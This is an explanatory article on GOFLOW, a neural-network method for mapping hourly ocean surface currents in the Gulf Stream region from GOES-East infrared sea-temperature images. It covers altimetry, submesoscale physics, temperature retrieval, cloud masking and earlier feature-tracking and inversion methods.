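# GOFLOW: mapping ocean currents from weather-satellite temperature images

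## What GOFLOW does and why currents are hard to measure from space

GOFLOW (Geostationary Ocean Flow) is a method for mapping ocean surface currents every hour from a weather satellite's thermal images. Warm and cool water form patterns on the sea surface, and currents move these patterns. A neural network trained on a simulated ocean infers the currents from that movement. Luc Lenain, Kaushik Srinivasan, Roy Barkan and Nick Pizzo introduced the method in "An unprecedented view of ocean currents from geostationary satellites", published in *Nature Geoscience* on 13 April 2026. Their maps cover the Gulf Stream region of the western North Atlantic, which is in view of the American geostationary satellite GOES-East. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so it can image the same water repeatedly.

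According to a University of California San Diego press release reprinted in *Water Planet Recon* (Cowing, 2026), the project began in 2023, when Lenain, an oceanographer at the university's Scripps Institution of Oceanography, was looking through GOES-East thermal images of the North Atlantic. The satellite produces these images as often as every five minutes. Between the passing clouds, he could see the Gulf Stream in the temperature patterns, and he began looking for a way to turn what he saw into a measurement.

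The universities give different accounts of who led the work. San Diego names Lenain and Srinivasan, who is at the University of California, Los Angeles, as co-leaders. So does the University of Rhode Island, where Pizzo works, in *New satellite-based AI approach reveals ocean currents in unprecedented detail* (2026). In *Seeing the Ocean Like Never Before*, Tel Aviv University credits its own professor, Barkan, with leading the study. The citation in *Codebase for training GOFLOW* (2025), the team's public record of its code and trained network, lists Lenain first and Srinivasan second. That fits the San Diego account better, though author order is weak evidence of who led. Grants from the US Office of Naval Research, NASA and the European Research Council supported the project.

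### Ships, shore radar and drifting buoys

The most direct way to measure a current is to put an instrument in it. Research ships carry acoustic Doppler current profilers, which send pulses of sound into the water and calculate its velocity from the change in pitch of the echoes. A profiler measures currents at many depths, but only along the ship's track and only when a ship passes. Qiu, Nakano and colleagues (2017), in *Submesoscale transition from geostrophic flows to internal waves*, used measurements from 2004 to 2016 to describe the currents along one line, the 137°E meridian in the northwest Pacific. Small flows are especially hard to measure from a ship. McWilliams (2016), in *Submesoscale currents in the ocean*, points out that they are too large for a ship's instruments to measure all at once, yet small and quick enough to change during a typical survey.

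Coastal radar is much faster. Stations on shore bounce radio waves off the sea surface, and each station measures how fast the water moves towards or away from it. Where the coverage of two or more stations overlaps, their readings can be combined into a full velocity. AmeriGEOSS's *Currents, HF Radar, US East Coast and Gulf of Mexico* describes the American product, which maps currents in the top half-metre of the sea every hour on a 1 km grid. Oceanographers would want about this resolution everywhere. But the maps extend only as far as the radars' range, and the Gulf Stream leaves the coast at Cape Hatteras and heads into the open Atlantic.

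Drifting buoys do reach the open ocean, and satellites track them. NOAA's *Hourly location, current velocity, and temperature collected from Global Drifter Program drifters* covers buoys worldwide. But each buoy drifts with the water, so it samples a single path and doesn't return to any place on a fixed schedule. Scattered paths like these are useful for checking a map of currents, but they are a poor substitute for one.

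### Working out a current from the height of the sea

For wide coverage, oceanographers have relied on altimetry, the measurement of sea surface height by radar from orbit. Height leads to current by way of the Earth's rotation. Water on a slope starts to run downhill, but the rotation deflects it (to the right in the northern hemisphere) until it is moving along the slope instead of down it. The downhill pressure force and the sideways effect of rotation then cancel. Oceanographers call this geostrophic balance, and it gives the eastward velocity u and the northward velocity v from the sea surface height η:

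u = −(g/f) ∂η/∂y  and  v = (g/f) ∂η/∂x

Here x points east, y points north, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The Coriolis parameter f equals 2Ω sin φ, where Ω is the Earth's rotation rate, 7.29 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second, and φ is the latitude.

Suppose the sea rises by 1 m over 100 km at 38 degrees north, roughly as it does across the Gulf Stream. The slope is 10⁻⁵ and f is 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ per second, so the speed is 9.81 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.1 m/s. The current runs with the higher water on its right. A strong ocean current therefore has a slope of one centimetre per kilometre, which radar altimeters are precise enough to detect.

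A conventional altimeter measures sea height only along the line directly beneath it, and it returns to the same line about every ten days, according to the University of Rhode Island. The standard maps, known as AVISO, fill the gaps between lines by blending several days of altimeter tracks. Archer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-swath satellite altimetry unveils global submesoscale ocean dynamics*, give the maps' effective resolution as about 150 km and 15 days. A new map comes out every day on a quarter-degree grid, but because its effective resolution is much coarser than that, it is not a snapshot of that day's currents.

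SWOT, a satellite launched in December 2022, solves the problem of spatial detail but not that of infrequent coverage. It measures sea surface height across a swath 120 km wide, with detail down to about a kilometre. Off South Africa, it detected an eddy 15 km in radius that was missing from the conventional map. But the satellite takes 21 days to repeat its tracks, and an eddy of that size can change a lot in one day.

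The formula also limits how accurately better height data can measure currents. Geostrophic balance holds when the flow is broad, changes slowly and lies well away from the equator. The South African eddy is not broad enough. Applied to SWOT's heights, the formula gives it a speed of about 1 m/s, but water moving in so tight a circle also feels a centrifugal force. When Archer and colleagues included that force, the estimate fell to about 0.5 m/s. Fast change is a worse problem, because waves inside the ocean also raise and lower its surface. In the Andaman Sea, SWOT recorded wave packets 20 cm high with a wavelength of 5 km. Applying the formula to those heights would give an absurd current of 12 m/s. Near the equator, f approaches zero, and because the formula divides by f, small errors in height cause enormous errors in velocity.

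The length scale at which the balance breaks down varies by region. Qiu and colleagues found that balanced flow gave way to internal waves at a scale of less than 15 km in the eddy-rich Kuroshio, Japan's counterpart to the Gulf Stream, but at more than 200 km in the calmer North Equatorial Current.

Yaradoddi, Wang and Serghine (2026), in *From Sea Surface Height to Velocity*, tested the geostrophic formula in a simulated ocean, where the true velocity is known at every point, unlike in the real one. In an energetic region southwest of South Africa, the formula's estimate of surface currents had a typical (root-mean-square) speed error of 0.125 m/s, and its direction was off by 35 degrees on average. At 53 m depth the speed error was only 0.069 m/s. The error is larger near the surface largely because the wind drives currents there that have little effect on the sea's slope. These currents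 are part of the ageostrophic flow, which is any flow that geostrophic balance does not account for.

### Scales, spin, spreading and stretching

Oceanographers sort eddies and fronts by size. Mesoscale eddies are roughly 50 to several hundred kilometres across and last for weeks or months. Submesoscale fronts and eddies are roughly 1 to 50 km across and change over hours to days. Authors define these ranges differently. McWilliams puts the submesoscale at 0.1 to 10 km, while Archer and colleagues extend it to 100 km. McWilliams also argues that how strongly the Earth's rotation controls the flow is a more fundamental difference than size.

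The Rossby number, Ro = U/(fL), measures that control, where U is a typical speed and L a typical width. At 38 degrees north, a current of 0.5 m/s that varies over 100 km has a Rossby number of about 0.06, and geostrophic balance describes it well. If the same current varies over 5 km, the number rises to 1.1, and rotation is only one of several forces of similar strength.

To see what a flow does to the water it carries, oceanographers look at how velocity changes from place to place. The work on GOFLOW repeatedly uses three combinations of these changes. *Submesoscale circulation in the Northern Gulf of Mexico* (2015) defines two of them, divergence and strain, in the same way.

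| Quantity | Formula | What it looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vorticity, ζ | ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y | A raft turns as it drifts, anticlockwise where ζ is positive |
| Divergence, δ | ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y | A ring of floating corks widens where δ is positive and closes up where it is negative |
| Strain, σ | √((∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y)² + (∂v/∂x + ∂u/∂y)²) | A round patch of oil draws out into a long streak |

All three are rates measured per second, as is f, so dividing them by f gives numbers without units that can be compared across latitudes. A raft in water with ζ/f = 1 at 38 degrees north would take about 39 hours to turn once, which is fast for the ocean. *A conservation theorem for the f plane* (2021) identifies submesoscale flow by vorticity comparable to f, whereas mesoscale vorticity is typically about a tenth of f.

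Divergence is especially hard to measure from space. Geostrophic flow follows the contours of sea level, and it neither spreads nor converges over an area small enough for the Coriolis parameter f to be nearly constant. A current map calculated with the geostrophic formula therefore has essentially no divergence at these scales, however detailed the height data are.

### Why flows a few kilometres wide matter

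Divergence is worth the effort to measure because it shows where water moves vertically. Water cannot pile up, so it sinks where surface currents converge, and deeper water rises where they spread apart. If water converges at a tenth of f at 38 degrees north, evenly from the surface down to 50 m, the water at 50 m sinks at about 39 m a day. This is much slower than a horizontal current of 1 m/s, but it is fast enough to carry water through the sunlit layer in a few days.

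Ocean measurements fall in the same range. *Observations reveal vertical transport induced by submesoscale front* reports vertical speeds of 10 to 100 m a day at fronts 0.1 to 10 km wide, and *Impact of ageostrophic dynamics on the predictability of Lagrangian trajectories* (2024) reports that submesoscale vertical speeds are about ten times those of mesoscale eddies. So although the larger eddies hold most of the ocean's kinetic energy, much of the exchange between the surface and the water below happens in narrow features that can form and disappear between two altimeter passes.

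Heat is the best-quantified part of that transport. Su, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ocean submesoscales as a key component of the global heat budget*, used a global simulation with a grid of about 2 km. Submesoscale flows in the simulation carried an average of 9 watts per square metre upwards, compared with 1.5 for mesoscale eddies, and in winter they carried 20 to 100 over most of the middle latitudes. When a front slumps, its lighter, warmer water rises and the heavier, colder water beside it sinks, and both movements transport heat upwards. Callies, Ferrari and colleagues (2015), in *Seasonality in submesoscale turbulence*, instead describe such flows as taking heat down into the interior. The simulation resolved only features of 10 to 50 km, so these totals leave out the narrowest flows. Su and colleagues expect that including them would increase the upward transport.

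For carbon, sinking matters more than rising because water that has absorbed carbon dioxide at the surface must sink before the deep ocean can store the gas. Nutrients must rise from the dark interior to the sunlit layer where plankton grow. According to *The influence of geostrophic strain on oceanic ageostrophic motion and surface chlorophyll*, upwelling in mesoscale eddies supplies only 20 to 30 percent of the annual nutrient requirement, and submesoscale motion is a leading candidate for supplying some of the rest.

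This last idea is in dispute. *The role of submesoscale currents in structuring marine ecosystems* (Lévy, Franks and Smith, 2018) reviews observations and models and concludes that the vertical currents may be too shallow to raise productivity much. However, *Ubiquity and seasonality of deep submesoscales in the Southern Ocean* points to growing evidence of submesoscale activity as deep as 1,000 m. The answer probably varies by region, and a surface map alone cannot show how deep a current reaches.

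Simulations have supplied much of this evidence, but they may underestimate the strength of small eddies. Archer and colleagues found that the sea-level signals of submesoscale eddies in SWOT's data were about three times as large as in the highest-resolution global simulations. They also estimated that water in one eddy in the Kuroshio region was sinking at 6 to 14 m a day, based on how much the eddy's spin changed between two satellite passes less than twelve hours apart.

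Tel Aviv University describes GOFLOW's maps as the first direct satellite measurements of horizontal divergence. They are less direct than that suggests, because a neural network infers the divergence from temperature. But GOFLOW can map divergence across a whole region for every hour in which the satellite has a clear view of the sea, whereas the SWOT estimate depended on two well-timed passes over a single eddy.

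## Preparing the satellite temperature images

The GOFLOW network produces each map from three images of sea surface temperature (SST) one hour apart, according to *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* (2025), the team's public record of its maps and test results. The record describes no altimetry or wind inputs that might expose a bad temperature reading, so a fault in the images can cause the network to map a current that isn't there.

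### The imager on GOES-East

GOES-East is a position above the equator at 75.2 degrees west that a series of satellites has occupied. GOES-16 held it from 18 December 2017 (NOAA, *GOES Operational Status*) until GOES-19 replaced it on 7 April 2025 (NOAA, *GOES-19 Operational Declaration as GOES-East*, 2025), so GOES-16 took the 2023 images used for GOFLOW's published maps. Both satellites carry the same type of camera, the Advanced Baseline Imager, so running GOFLOW on current images should be fairly easy.

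The imager records 16 spectral bands, ten of them infrared. According to NOAA's *Instruments*, its default schedule since April 2019 has been to image the whole visible face of the Earth every 10 minutes and a 5,000 km by 3,000 km rectangle around the continental United States every five minutes. The previous generation of satellites had infrared pixels about 4 km wide. The present ones are 2 km wide directly below the satellite and wider elsewhere.

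Away from the point directly below the satellite, it views the sea at a slant, which stretches the pixels. At 38 degrees north and 70 degrees west, in the path of the Gulf Stream, the line of sight is about 44 degrees from the vertical. By geometry, each pixel there covers about 2.1 km from east to west and 2.9 km from north to south. At 60 degrees of arc from the point below the satellite, the longer side reaches 5.9 km. A feature has to span at least two pixels to show up, so in the Gulf Stream the imager will miss most features narrower than about 6 km, including those at the smaller end of the submesoscale.

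Time resolution is less of a constraint, because the satellite takes an image every five minutes and GOFLOW needs only one an hour. The extra images could still help, because clouds move and uncover areas they hid earlier, and because averaging several images reduces random noise. But a current of 1 m/s carries a front 3.6 km in an hour, so averaging over the full hour would blur the front by more than a pixel.

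### From infrared radiation to a temperature

The sea emits infrared radiation, most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Air absorbs much of the infrared but lets some ranges, called windows, through fairly well. RAMMB/CIRA's *Comparison of 16-band GOES-R Advanced Baseline Imager (ABI) with EOS MODIS bands* lists the imager's bands, and the most useful for measuring sea surface temperature are at 3.9, 8.5, 10.35, 11.2 and 12.3 micrometres. The 3.9-micrometre band is the most sensitive to temperature, but it also picks up reflected sunlight, so it works best at night.

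The first step is to calibrate the detector, which the imager does in orbit, so that its signal becomes a radiance (the power arriving per unit of area, angle and wavelength). Planck's law then links the radiance B to a temperature T:

B(λ, T) = (2hc²/λ⁵) / (exp(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here λ is the wavelength, h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant. Solving for T gives the brightness temperature, the temperature a perfect emitter would need to produce that radiance. Near 25°C, a one-degree difference changes the radiance at 11.2 micrometres by about 1.5 percent, so a useful temperature map needs a very steady detector.

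Brightness temperature is usually lower than the sea's real temperature, because water vapour absorbs some of the sea's radiation and emits less of its own from higher, colder air. The standard correction exploits the fact that vapour absorbs more at 12.3 micrometres than at 11.2. The more vapour there is, the further apart the two readings lie, and in its simplest form the correction is

SST ≈ T₁₁ + γ(T₁₁ − T₁₂)

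where T₁₁ and T₁₂ are the brightness temperatures in the two bands. The factor γ depends on how strongly vapour absorbs in each, and a value of about 2 is reasonable for illustration. If the bands read 22.0°C and 20.5°C, the estimate is 22.0 + 2 × 1.5, or 25.0°C. Working formulas add terms for the viewing angle, since a slanted path crosses more air (about 40 percent more at the Gulf Stream than straight down). Agencies commonly fit the coefficients to buoy measurements. The 10.35 band suffers less from vapour than its neighbours, and the Trinidad and Tobago Meteorological Service calls it the "clean" window.

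This correction amplifies noise, which matters more for mapping currents than for forecasting weather. With γ = 2 the formula amounts to 3T₁₁ − 2T₁₂, so independent random errors of equal size in the two bands combine to √(3² + 2²), or 3.6, times the error in either. Noise of 0.05°C in each band becomes 0.18°C in the SST. That is tolerable for a forecaster who wants the average temperature of a large patch of sea, but it may hide a faint filament a few pixels wide. One remedy is to smooth the difference T₁₁ − T₁₂ over tens of kilometres before adding it back, assuming that humidity varies more gradually than sea surface temperature.

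Even a perfect correction gives only the temperature of the water's surface skin. Radiation at these wavelengths escapes from roughly the top hundredth of a millimetre, which loses heat to the air and is typically 0.1 to 0.3°C colder than the water just beneath. An ocean model computes the average temperature of a layer instead. The difference matters little when it is about the same on both sides of a front, because the image still shows the front's shape and position, but it becomes a problem in calm, sunny weather.

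### Clouds, and fronts mistaken for clouds

Most clouds block infrared radiation from the sea, so software must find and discard the cloudy pixels. A typical cloud mask applies several tests, which rely on cloud tops usually being colder than the sea, reflecting sunlight by day, and varying a lot in temperature from one pixel to the next.

An ocean front can fail some of the same tests. For example, a three-by-three block of pixels at the edge of the Gulf Stream might have columns at 24, 22.5 and 21°C. Its standard deviation would be 1.2°C, compared with about 0.2°C for uniform water with the noise calculated above. A mask that rejects any block with a standard deviation above 0.5°C would therefore remove the front. A test for unexpectedly cold pixels can remove an entire eddy if the eddy has carried cold water into a warm region and the test relies on the region's normal temperature.

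Martin, Manucharyan and Klein (2026), in *Generative data assimilation highlights fronts as key regulators of ocean energy cascade*, report this problem in images from Meteosat, Europe's geostationary weather satellites. They mapped currents around southern Africa using an SST product that came with cloud masking, atmospheric corrections and quality flags already applied. They write that the mask "appears to sometimes" remove mesoscale eddies and submesoscale fronts. This is an impression, without an error rate, and the mask's thresholds may differ from those for GOES. But the mechanism is general enough that anyone who tracks fronts from space should expect the same problem.

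The losses would also fall in the areas that matter most. In the same team's reconstructions, water converging faster than 0.2f covered only 1.7 percent of the area but accounted for 28 percent of the kinetic energy passing from motions larger than 5 km to smaller ones. A mask could hide most of that water while removing little of the image.

Martin and colleagues point out that Lenain's team used lower-level data, which have had less processing. Satellite agencies call calibrated radiance Level 1, a temperature for each original pixel Level 2, and temperatures on a regular grid Level 3. GOFLOW's data record refers to a geostationary sea surface temperature (SST) product, which suggests that the team began with Level 2. Less-processed data let researchers set their own cloud tests and keep the sharp fronts, but a more lenient mask lets through more cloud, and researchers have to make some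 corrections themselves. Martin and colleagues preferred data with those corrections already made.

The choice also reflects what each method needs. Martin and colleagues reconstruct 12-hour averages, so they could pool the hourly images within each half-day and drop any grid point with fewer than three good readings. That removes many stray errors. GOFLOW follows changes from one hour to the next and cannot pool its images over half a day without losing the motion it is meant to detect. (How to fill the gaps that real clouds leave is a separate problem.)

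### Temperature or its gradient

A temperature image contains the patterns that currents move, along with much that has little to do with currents, such as the season and any leftover bias from the vapour correction. Taking the gradient removes most of this. The gradient's magnitude is the rate at which temperature changes across the surface:

|∇T| = √((∂T/∂x)² + (∂T/∂y)²)

Suppose the water is 20°C on one side of a front and 22°C on the other, 10 km away. The gradient is 0.2°C per kilometre. If the afternoon sun warms both sides by 0.5°C, they reach 20.5°C and 22.5°C, and the gradient is still 0.2°C per kilometre.

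Taking the logarithm of the gradient makes weak features visible next to strong ones. The edge of the Gulf Stream might have a gradient of 0.5°C per kilometre, and a faint filament nearby might have one of 0.01°C per kilometre. On an ordinary brightness scale, the filament would be fifty times dimmer and practically invisible. The base-10 logarithms are −0.3 and −2.0, so both features show up in one image. The logarithm also makes proportional errors harmless, because they leave the pattern unchanged. If humid air weakens every temperature contrast by 20 percent, the logarithm drops by 0.1 everywhere.

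Using the gradient magnitude has two drawbacks. The 0.18°C noise from the vapour correction creates a false gradient of nearly 0.09°C per kilometre between neighbouring pixels 2.9 km apart, about nine times the filament's gradient, so the image needs smoothing first, which removes some of the finest detail. The magnitude also doesn't show which side of a front is warmer, which is a clue to the direction of the current along it.

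GOFLOW's network may receive log-gradients as input, but this is unconfirmed. The description of *Codebase for training GOFLOW* and the data record both give the input as SST snapshots. The file of results from the satellite is named "preds_lgt_0.2_GOES_2023.nc", though, and "lgt" could plausibly stand for the log of the gradient of temperature. A figure from the *Nature Geoscience* paper, which Cowing reproduces, also shows a GOES map of the log-gradient beside GOFLOW's vorticity. This evidence is compatible with the wording about snapshots, because software can load temperatures and convert them before passing them to the network. If the network takes plain temperatures, it can still learn to compare neighbouring pixels, but it is not guaranteed to ignore a uniform offset.

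### How faults look in the images

Real daytime warming is often uneven, so taking the gradient doesn't remove it. In light wind, the sun heats a shallow surface layer that mixes little with the water below. Suppose the surface warms by 1.5°C in a calm patch and by 0.2°C under a breeze alongside, with a transition 5 km wide. This creates a false front of 0.26°C per kilometre in the image, stronger than the real one in the example above. The false front appears during the day, follows the edge of the calm patch as the wind moves it, and fades after sunset.

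The GOFLOW map that Cowing reproduces dates from 18:30 UTC on 13 April 2023, or about 1:50 p.m. solar time at 70 degrees west, close to the usual peak of this warming. The map could still be accurate, because a moderate breeze is enough to mix the heat down. Comparing afternoon maps with those from the night before would be a simple way to check for errors caused by the warming.

Thin cloud that the mask misses leaves a cold smear or streak, often with soft edges. Replacing only 2 percent of the sea's radiation with that of a cloud 40°C colder lowers the 11.2-micrometre reading by about 0.7°C. Cloud's speed usually distinguishes it from water, since cloud in a 10 m/s wind travels 36 km in an hour, whereas water in a 2 m/s current travels about 7 km. Low cloud in a gentle wind is harder to distinguish because it moves more slowly and its temperature is closer to the sea's.

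If the satellite's pointing is slightly off, every feature, including coastlines, shifts by the same amount and in the same direction from one image to the next. The network could then produce a false current across the whole scene. Comparing the position of land between images can reveal the error, although this helps less far offshore.

Summer images can be hard to use even when they contain no errors. Strong sun evens out the surface temperature, which reduces the contrast across the Gulf Stream's edge while the current still flows beneath. A log-gradient version of the image amplifies faint differences, but this fills it with speckle from the detector. Neither the original image nor the log-gradient version gives the network much information about how the water is moving.

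### Satellites over other oceans

The team is working to extend GOFLOW globally, according to Cowing, and will need other satellites to do so. The main candidates differ in image sharpness and in how often they scan.

| Satellite | Position | Infrared pixel directly below | Full view every | Major currents in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOES-East | 75.2° W | 2 km | 10 minutes | Gulf Stream |
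| GOES-West | 137° W | 2 km | 10 minutes | California Current |
| Himawari (Japan) | 140.7° E | 2 km | 10 minutes | Kuroshio, East Australian Current |
| Meteosat Second Generation | 0° | 3 km | 15 minutes | Agulhas Current |

Himawari looks like the easiest satellite to use next. Its imager is closely related to the one on GOES-East, and its viewing angle for the Kuroshio is similar to GOES-East's for the Gulf Stream.

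GOES-West has the same imager as GOES-East, and NOAA lists GOES-18 as the current GOES-West satellite. The GOES-West archive has more gaps because the previous satellite, GOES-17, had a faulty cooling system and lost some infrared images at night around the equinoxes. By April 2021, GOES-17 was delivering 94 percent of its intended data. NOAA had the cooling system redesigned for the next two satellites.

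Meteosat's older imager has the coarsest resolution of the four. In the middle of the Agulhas Return Current, south-east of Africa, its pixels measure about 3 by 6 km, and the product Martin and colleagues used has a 0.05-degree grid, or about 5.5 km from north to south. The newer Meteosat Third Generation imager scans every 10 minutes with infrared pixels of 2 km or less, similar to GOES.

China's FengYun-4B also covers Asia, but its viewpoint has changed. In *Huayu*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used its infrared images to estimate rainfall every 15 minutes, and they had to re-centre their maps from 133 to 105 degrees east at the end of January 2024. A record of ocean currents that spans such a move would have different pixel shapes before and after it.

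These satellites are poor substitutes for one another. In July 2026 a fault put GOES-19 out of service for most of a day, its first major outage in its current role. Mersereau (2026), in *Critical weather satellite returning to duty after major malfunction*, noted that GOES-West offers some redundancy. That is true for weather, but at 70 degrees west in the Gulf Stream, GOES-West is only about 9 degrees above the horizon. Its pixels there are 14 km long, too coarse for most of the fronts and eddies that GOFLOW is designed to map.

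## Turning moving temperature patterns into velocities

Water keeps most of its heat as it drifts, so the temperature pattern on the sea surface drifts with it. The heat equation for the surface describes how:

∂T/∂t + u ∂T/∂x + v ∂T/∂y = s

T is the surface temperature, and u and v are the eastward and northward velocities. The first term is the rate at which the temperature changes at a fixed point. The next two describe transport by the current, which replaces the water at that point with warmer or colder water from upstream. The term s covers everything else that changes the temperature. *SSTODE* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this equation to forecast sea temperature and includes two of these other effects. Small eddies mix heat and blur temperature contrasts, and the surface gains or loses heat through sunlight, infrared radiation, evaporation and contact with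 the air.

Suppose a current of 0.5 m/s carries warm water straight across a front with a gradient of 0.2°C per kilometre. The water moves 1.8 km in an hour, so the temperature at a fixed point rises by 0.36°C. A net heating of 500 watts per square metre, spread through a mixed layer 20 m deep, adds only about 0.02°C in that hour. But if the air is calm and the heat stays in the top metre, it adds 0.44°C, and a method that ignores s would convert this warming into a false current of 0.6 m/s.

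### Why one equation is not enough

Even if s were known exactly, each pixel would supply one equation for two unknown velocities. If a straight front runs due north, temperature varies only from west to east, so ∂T/∂y is zero and v drops out of the equation. The images would look the same whether the water was flowing north at 2 m/s or standing still. For a straight front in any direction, the images show how fast the water moves across the temperature contours but not how fast it moves along them.

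Sharma, Rypina and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic Reconstruction of a Two-Dimensional Velocity Field from an Observed Diffusive Scalar*, describe the along-contour part of the flow as lying in the problem's null space, meaning that it has no effect on the data. This is a problem for oceanographers because the strongest currents, such as the Gulf Stream, tend to run along fronts. The Gulf Stream's speed also varies across its width. This variation is vorticity, and along a straight stretch of front it doesn't affect the data either.

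Real fronts bend, so the contours at neighbouring pixels can run in different directions. If two such pixels share one velocity, their two equations give both of its components. The directions need to differ substantially, because with contours only 10 degrees apart, independent errors in the two measurements produce an error about eight times as large in the along-contour speed.

Sharma and colleagues worked out what extra measurement would determine the velocity. Their method assumes that the flow has no divergence and that the velocity has been measured along a line that crosses the temperature contours, for example from a ship. The calculation starts on that line and steps along each contour, updating the velocity from the shape of the temperature field. If the rate of mixing is known, the ship needs to measure only one velocity component. The method requires a ship in the right place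 and second derivatives of temperature, which magnify noise. The assumption of no divergence is a more serious limitation for the submesoscale.

### Matching patches between images

Maximum cross-correlation avoids the heat equation and looks for the same pattern in two images. Meteorologists were already tracking clouds this way when Emery, Thomas and colleagues (1986), in *An objective method for computing advective surface velocities*, applied it to the temperature of the sea. They took a template of 22 by 22 pixels from one infrared image and searched for it within a 32 by 32 square of a later image. The template fits into that square in 121 positions. For each position, a computer calculates the correlation

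r = Σ(A − Ā)(B − B̄) / √(Σ(A − Ā)² Σ(B − B̄)²)

where A stands for the values in the template, B for the values beneath it in the second image, and the bars for averages. A perfect match gives r = 1. The displacement with the highest r, divided by the time between the images, is the velocity. Emery and colleagues matched temperature gradients instead of the temperatures themselves.

To get both components from one match, the method assumes that the whole patch moves at a single velocity without turning or stretching. A patch that contains only a straight front has no unique best match, because the template fits equally well anywhere along the front. Real fronts have kinks and small eddies that travel along them, so motion along a front can still be tracked. *Ocean surface currents computed from sequential infrared satellite images*, Emery's later report to the US Office of Naval Research,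 describes this motion as the main thing that image sequences depict. But a kink doesn't always travel at the speed of the water. Large meanders in the Gulf Stream move much more slowly than the current flowing through them, so tracking a meander would underestimate the current. Emery's report lists rotation and the displacement of the front itself as motions that the method had yet to resolve.

Researchers have since applied cross-correlation to long records and other kinds of image. *Chaotic stirring by a mesoscale surface-ocean flow* uses seven years of currents calculated this way off eastern Australia, though clouds left extensive gaps. In *Computing Coastal Ocean Surface Currents From Infrared and Ocean Color Satellite Imagery*, Crocker, Matthews and colleagues (2007) extended the technique to ocean-colour images, which show where plankton and sediment are. *Deriving Coastal Sea Surface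 Current by Integrating a Tide Model* (2025) uses a tide model to restrict the matching.

In April 2026, Baig, Qazi and Mumtaz used the method to correct forecasts of ocean currents off Galicia, in north-west Spain (*Near-Real-Time Assimilation of Satellite-Derived Ocean Surface Currents*). Their images came from polar-orbiting satellites and had pixels 1.1 km wide. They used templates of 10 by 10 pixels and rejected any match with r below 0.6. The resulting currents typically differed from coastal radar measurements by 0.11 m/s.

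Every three hours, Baig and colleagues blended these currents with forecasts from several ocean models, using a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its expected error. The blend improved on the forecasts alone, and its error was lowest, at 0.18 m/s, when each update used 9 to 12 current maps. They filled gaps in the maps with a nominal current of 0.001 m/s, which looks questionable because it may have pulled the forecast currents towards zero under cloud.

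They also discarded pairs of images taken an hour or less apart, because the currents estimated from them were too noisy. GOFLOW's images are one hour apart, so this rule would exclude consecutive pairs.

### Less than a pixel an hour

The noise arises because the pixels are large compared with the distance the water moves. A current of 0.5 m/s moves water 1.8 km in an hour, which is less than the width of an infrared pixel from GOES-East, 2 km at best. Over an hour, a method that matches whole 2 km pixels can measure speeds only in steps of 0.56 m/s, so it would record a current of 0.25 m/s as still water. In the Gulf Stream, where the slanting view stretches the pixels, the steps are about 0.58 m/s from east to west and 0.81 m/s from north to south.

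Waiting longer between images makes the steps smaller but gives the pattern more time to deform. The table shows both effects for 2 km pixels. Its last two columns treat strain and vorticity separately, setting each equal to f at 38 degrees north, a value typical of strong submesoscale flow.

| Time between images | Distance moved at 0.5 m/s | Speed step | Stretching of a round patch | Turning of a patch |
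| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 0.15 km | 6.7 m/s | 1% | 1° |
| 1 hour | 1.8 km | 0.56 m/s | 18% | 9° |
| 3 hours | 5.4 km | 0.19 m/s | 62% | 28° |
| 6 hours | 10.8 km | 0.09 m/s | 164% | 56° |

After six hours the speed step is an acceptable 0.09 m/s, but the strain has drawn a round patch 10 km across into a streak 26 km long and 4 km wide, which no longer resembles the template. In a mesoscale eddy, where strain and vorticity are about a tenth of f, the patch stretches by only 10 percent and turns by less than 6 degrees in the same time. Matching over several hours therefore works reasonably well for large eddies but poorly for small ones.

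Interpolation can estimate displacements to a fraction of a pixel. The computer fits a smooth curve to the correlations around the best match and takes the position of the curve's peak as the displacement. This works well for a sharp pattern with little noise, but an hourly map of weak currents would depend almost entirely on interpolation.

*Estimating Velocity Vector Fields of Atmospheric Winds using Transport Gaussian Processes* (Fahmy, Battagliola and Guinness, 2025) describes the same trade-off in NOAA's wind maps, which track clouds and water vapour in GOES images. A wind of 24 km/h moves a cloud about one pixel in five minutes. NOAA has images every five minutes, but its algorithm compares images taken 30 minutes apart, by which time the cloud has moved 12 km. Water moving at 0.5 m/s would take nearly seven hours to travel that far.

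Fahmy and colleagues also point out that the patch can't be too small, because noise would dominate the match, or too large, because the wind varies across it. In the Gulf Stream, a patch of 10 by 10 GOES pixels covers about 21 by 29 km. Many submesoscale eddies would fit inside it, and the match would return only one average velocity for the whole patch.

### Solving the heat equation for the current

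The other traditional approach, inversion, uses the heat equation to work out which currents would produce the observed temperature changes. It doesn't need the pattern to move a whole pixel, so it is better suited than matching to hourly images. But it needs an extra assumption to supply the missing velocity component.

Vigan, Provost and colleagues (2000), in *Sea surface velocities from sea surface temperature image sequences*, used the heat balance to determine the flow across the temperature contours, then constrained the divergence and vorticity to determine the flow along them. They call the ambiguity in the flow along the contours the aperture problem, because a straight edge seen through a small hole looks the same however far it slides along its own length. Constraining divergence and vorticity is sensible for broad currents, where both are small. At a submesoscale front both can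 be comparable to f, so a tight constraint would make the estimates of them too small.

Chen (2010), in *A Global Optimal Solution With Higher Order Continuity*, instead assumed that u, v and s vary smoothly. He represented each as a surface controlled by a grid of points about ten pixels apart, so roughly a hundred pixels contribute to each set of three unknowns. He then adjusted the points until the heat equation fitted the images as closely as possible. In tests on a simulated flow, a finer grid gave larger errors because too few pixels constrained each point, and a much coarser grid blurred the eddies.

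Chen then tried the method on satellite images of the New York Bight taken about three and a half hours apart. The estimated currents broadly agreed with coastal radar measurements but differed in places. Another pair showed a warm ring, about 100 km across, that had broken away from the Gulf Stream. The method found clockwise rotation in most of the ring but almost no vorticity in its northern part. Chen attributes this to a lack of trackable features there, so a user of such a map could easily mistake missing information for calm water.

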